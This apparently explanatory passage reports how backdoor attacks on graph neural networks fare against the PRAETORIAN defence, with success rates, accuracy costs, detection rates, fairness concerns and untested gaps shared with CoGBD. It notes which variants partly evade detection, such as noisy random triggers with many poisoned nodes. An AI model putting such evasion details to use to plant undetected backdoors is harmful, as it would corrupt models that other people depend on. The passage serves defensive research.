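Three of the attacks on PRAETORIAN failed almost completely. A version of DPGBA trained against a copy of PRAETORIAN succeeded 98% of the time without the defence and never with it. However, clean accuracy was only 72% before the defence and 68% after it, so the attack still did damage. With the defence, attacks with several target labels succeeded at most 2.2% of the time, and an attack that used weaker triggers in the training data than at test time never succeeded.

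Clean-label attacks with a single trigger node were harder to detect. In the DPGBA version with ten poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN found only 26% of the trigger nodes, and the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 18%. In the corresponding UGBA version, the success rate fell from 92% to 7%. Poisoning more nodes made the triggers easier to find, and with 40 poisoned nodes, both versions succeeded less than 1% of the time.

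The remaining variant, which used random triggers with very noisy features, could exceed 80% under the defence, but only with many poisoned nodes or very large triggers. On Cora, this reduced clean accuracy by at least ten points on average. The paper's abstract presents a loss of that size as the consequence of evading PRAETORIAN, but its appendix reports average losses as low as two points on PubMed. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that simply checking how many edges each node has would reveal such large additions.

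Yang, Tang and colleagues warn that PRAETORIAN may also flag genuine nodes that are well connected or belong to unusual minorities, and that training the model against their labels could unfairly worsen its predictions for such groups. Calculating the scores took 43 seconds on Cora and 26 minutes on Arxiv.

Neither of the two defences from May 2026, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD, has been tested against the other's hardest cases. The PRAETORIAN experiments don't include SPEAR or any other attack that changes only features, and the main CoGBD experiments don't include clean-label attacks or attackers who know how the defence works.
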